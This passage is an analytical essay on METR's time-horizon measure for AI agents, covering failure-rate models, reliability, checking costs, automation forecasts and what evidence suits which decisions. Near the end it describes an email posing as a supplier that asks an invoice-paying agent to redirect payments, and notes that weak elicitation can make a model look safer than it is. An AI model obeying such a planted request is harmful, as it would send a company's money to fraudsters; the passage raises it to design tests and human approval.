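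Human completion times are least certain for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. An error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

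The rate of growth is more robust. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In its January revision, METR puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

### A constant chance of failure

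Many users need an agent to succeed far more often than half the time. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how much shorter the tasks would then have to be. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. Success then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

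*P*(success) = 2^(−*t* ÷ *h*)

An agent with a ten-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of ten-hour tasks and 25% of twenty-hour tasks. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can complete a day-long task can't necessarily complete one twice as long.

The horizon for a success rate *p* is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(*p*) ÷ ln(0.5). For an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is 10 × 0.322, or about 3.2 hours. The 99% horizon is 10 × 0.0145 hours, or about nine minutes.

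Under the model, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 as long as the 50% horizon, so it needs roughly six doublings to reach the 50% horizon's current length. If horizons double every seven months, agents would succeed on 99% of ten-hour tasks about three and a half years after they first succeeded on half of them. With a doubling time of 89 days, the wait would be about 18 months.

### Evidence for and against the model

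Ord's model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number per agent instead of two. The model would also make sense if long tasks have many steps and agents rarely recover from a mistake in any of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with the 15 minutes METR measured.

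The prediction was worse for GPT-5. The predicted 80% horizon was 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* when GPT-5 came out.

Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a number *k* that lets the failure rate change with task length:

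*P*(success) = 2^(−(*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original model. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6, while the figure for people was about 0.37. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon, the difference is large:

| Success rate | Longest task, constant rate | Longest task, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
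| 25% | 20 hours | 32 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

With *k* at 0.6, the agent does better on very long tasks than Ord first thought, but it reaches 99% success only on trivial tasks. But METR's curve, which fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, and Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

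The failure rate may also only appear to fall because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour, the rest have a half-life of ten hours, and the failure rate never changes within any task. Average success is 72% on one-hour tasks and 56% on two-hour tasks, so the chance of failure appears to drop from 28% in the first hour to 22% in the second. By the eleventh hour, it appears to be only 7%, because nearly all the successes on tasks that long come from the easier half.

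In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a curve like Hamilton's can't distinguish this mixture from a failure rate that really falls. Repeated runs provide more information. If each task has its own constant failure rate, Zhao's model implies that the horizon at which four runs all succeed half the time should be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Merlet Echavarría analyzed METR's data and found that it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this means that an agent's failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion.

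But this reasoning assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour. Zhao tested a similar assumption by giving the small open model Qwen3-8B chains of arithmetic. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48. Most of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse when its chain grew from 48 steps to 96.

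Arithmetic chains are much simpler than METR's tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, METR's data alone can't show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works. The nine-minute figure is only a rough illustration of how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to reach a higher success rate. A user who needs a 99% success rate should measure it on their own tasks.

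### Rapid gains and broad automation

Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, if their results hold for real software work, AI will be able within five years to automate many software tasks that take people a month. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for a general audience, argues that whether the true horizon is 12 or 16 hours hardly matters, and that policymakers should watch the slope of the curve. ErnestScribbler's results support this up to a point. If every horizon were 2.3 times too long, correcting the error would delay a forecast by only 1.2 doublings, or about three and a half months at the recent rate.

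Cotra's forecasts show how quickly the estimates have moved. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she considered that forecast much too conservative. In November, Cotra (2026) argued from a METR investigation at Anthropic, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that AI was already speeding up AI research dramatically and that a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded.

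Mazeika and colleagues give a different reason to expect broad automation. When calculators replaced people who did sums, those people could retrain for work that calculators couldn't do. An AI that could do all of today's remote work would probably have skills general enough to learn the jobs that displaced workers would retrain for.

Extrapolating from time horizons assumes, among other things, that the trend will continue for longer tasks. But equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that, for AI, going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

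The other step is generalising from tasks that a program can score to the rest of people's work. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models kept improving on tasks that a program can check, but that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. It also reports that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

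### Reliability and the cost of checking

Others expect agents to spread more slowly because finding failures and redoing the failed tasks is expensive. The forum post *Agent Economics: A BOTEC on Feasibility* makes a back-of-the-envelope calculation based on Ord's constant failure rate. An agent that retries until it succeeds needs 2^(*t* ÷ *h*) attempts on average, so its cost per success grows exponentially with task length, while a person's cost grows proportionally.

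Suppose each attempt by an agent costs 1% of what a person would charge for the task. The agent is then cheaper if it needs fewer than 100 attempts, which holds for tasks up to 6.6 times as long as its 50% horizon. If a person also has to check every attempt, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task, each attempt costs 11% of the human price and the limit falls to 3.2 times the horizon. Making the agent free would raise the limit only to 3.3 times, because checking accounts for nearly all of the cost.

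The post concludes that extending the range of profitable tasks depends mainly on longer horizons, and that cheaper models will do little. It argues that longer horizons require continual learning, a breakthrough some people expect in 5 to 20 years. That forecast is hard to reconcile with horizons that doubled every few months in 2025 and early 2026. The calculation also assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. GPT-5 always failed on about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon, so retrying would not have made those tasks profitable.

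*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolated METR horizons are 33 times as long as the tasks agents handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. He considers the agents' real abilities impressive but far below the forecasts. However, the longer figures come from converting models' scores on another index into METR's scale, not from METR's own measurements, so the conversion may explain part of the gap.

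Epoch AI also compared six leading models with the work of its own staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. One of the six, Claude Fable 5.2, completes 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two results are compatible because an employee's tasks often depend on knowledge of the organisation, while the index's projects come with a complete brief. Epoch AI's test is probably more relevant to a company filling a permanent job, and the index to one buying self-contained pieces of work.

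The view that automation will come slowly is most convincing where a person has to check the work. Automatic tests can often check software, so agents with long time horizons may automate software work quickly. Nobody has an equivalent test for a new research question or a building design. The Princeton study also found that reliability improved slowly on GAIA, which makes human checking hard to skip.

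### A single success as a warning

Kapoor and colleagues instead treat one successful run as an early warning. Their app experiment led them to alert Apple to the risk of spam, although nobody knew how often an agent could publish an app. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

A warning can be useful even if agents perform poorly on average, because misuse often needs only one success. Someone who submits spam apps can ignore the rejected ones. But a single success is weak evidence of when the ability will become common.

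### Choosing evidence for a decision

Someone could accept all three views at once. Agents might improve quickly, remain too unreliable for most unsupervised work, and already be good enough for some kinds of misuse. Which result matters depends on the decision and on who pays for a failure:

| Decision | Evidence needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should an app store prepare for automated spam? | Best case: whether any attempt succeeds, and its cost | Spammers can discard failures |
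| Should an agency try an agent first on each logo? | Average: success rate and cost of checking | Staff can reject bad work before the client sees it |
| Should a company let an agent pay invoices alone? | Worst case: how often serious errors occur, and how large they are | One wrong payment can cost more than many correct ones save |

Decisions about releasing powerful models also require evidence of the best a model can do. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, using information from Anthropic and a task that involved training a small language model efficiently. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. An average score on ordinary office tasks would have helped little with this question. A weak scaffold or a small budget could also have made the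 model look safer than it was, so evaluators who want to rule out an ability have to try hard to elicit it.

For the invoices, the company needs to count serious errors separately from minor ones. Rare errors take many runs to measure. If an agent makes no serious errors in 299 independent runs, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. That would still allow an average of up to ten serious errors per month on 1,000 monthly invoices.

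The runs must also resemble the real work. A test with 299 ordinary invoices can't show how the agent would respond to an email that claims to be from a supplier and asks it to send future payments to a new bank account. The company could include such emails in its tests. At first, it could also have a person approve every real payment and record what the agent would have done alone. If the record is good, the company could let the agent make routine payments and keep human approval for new bank details and unusually large sums.
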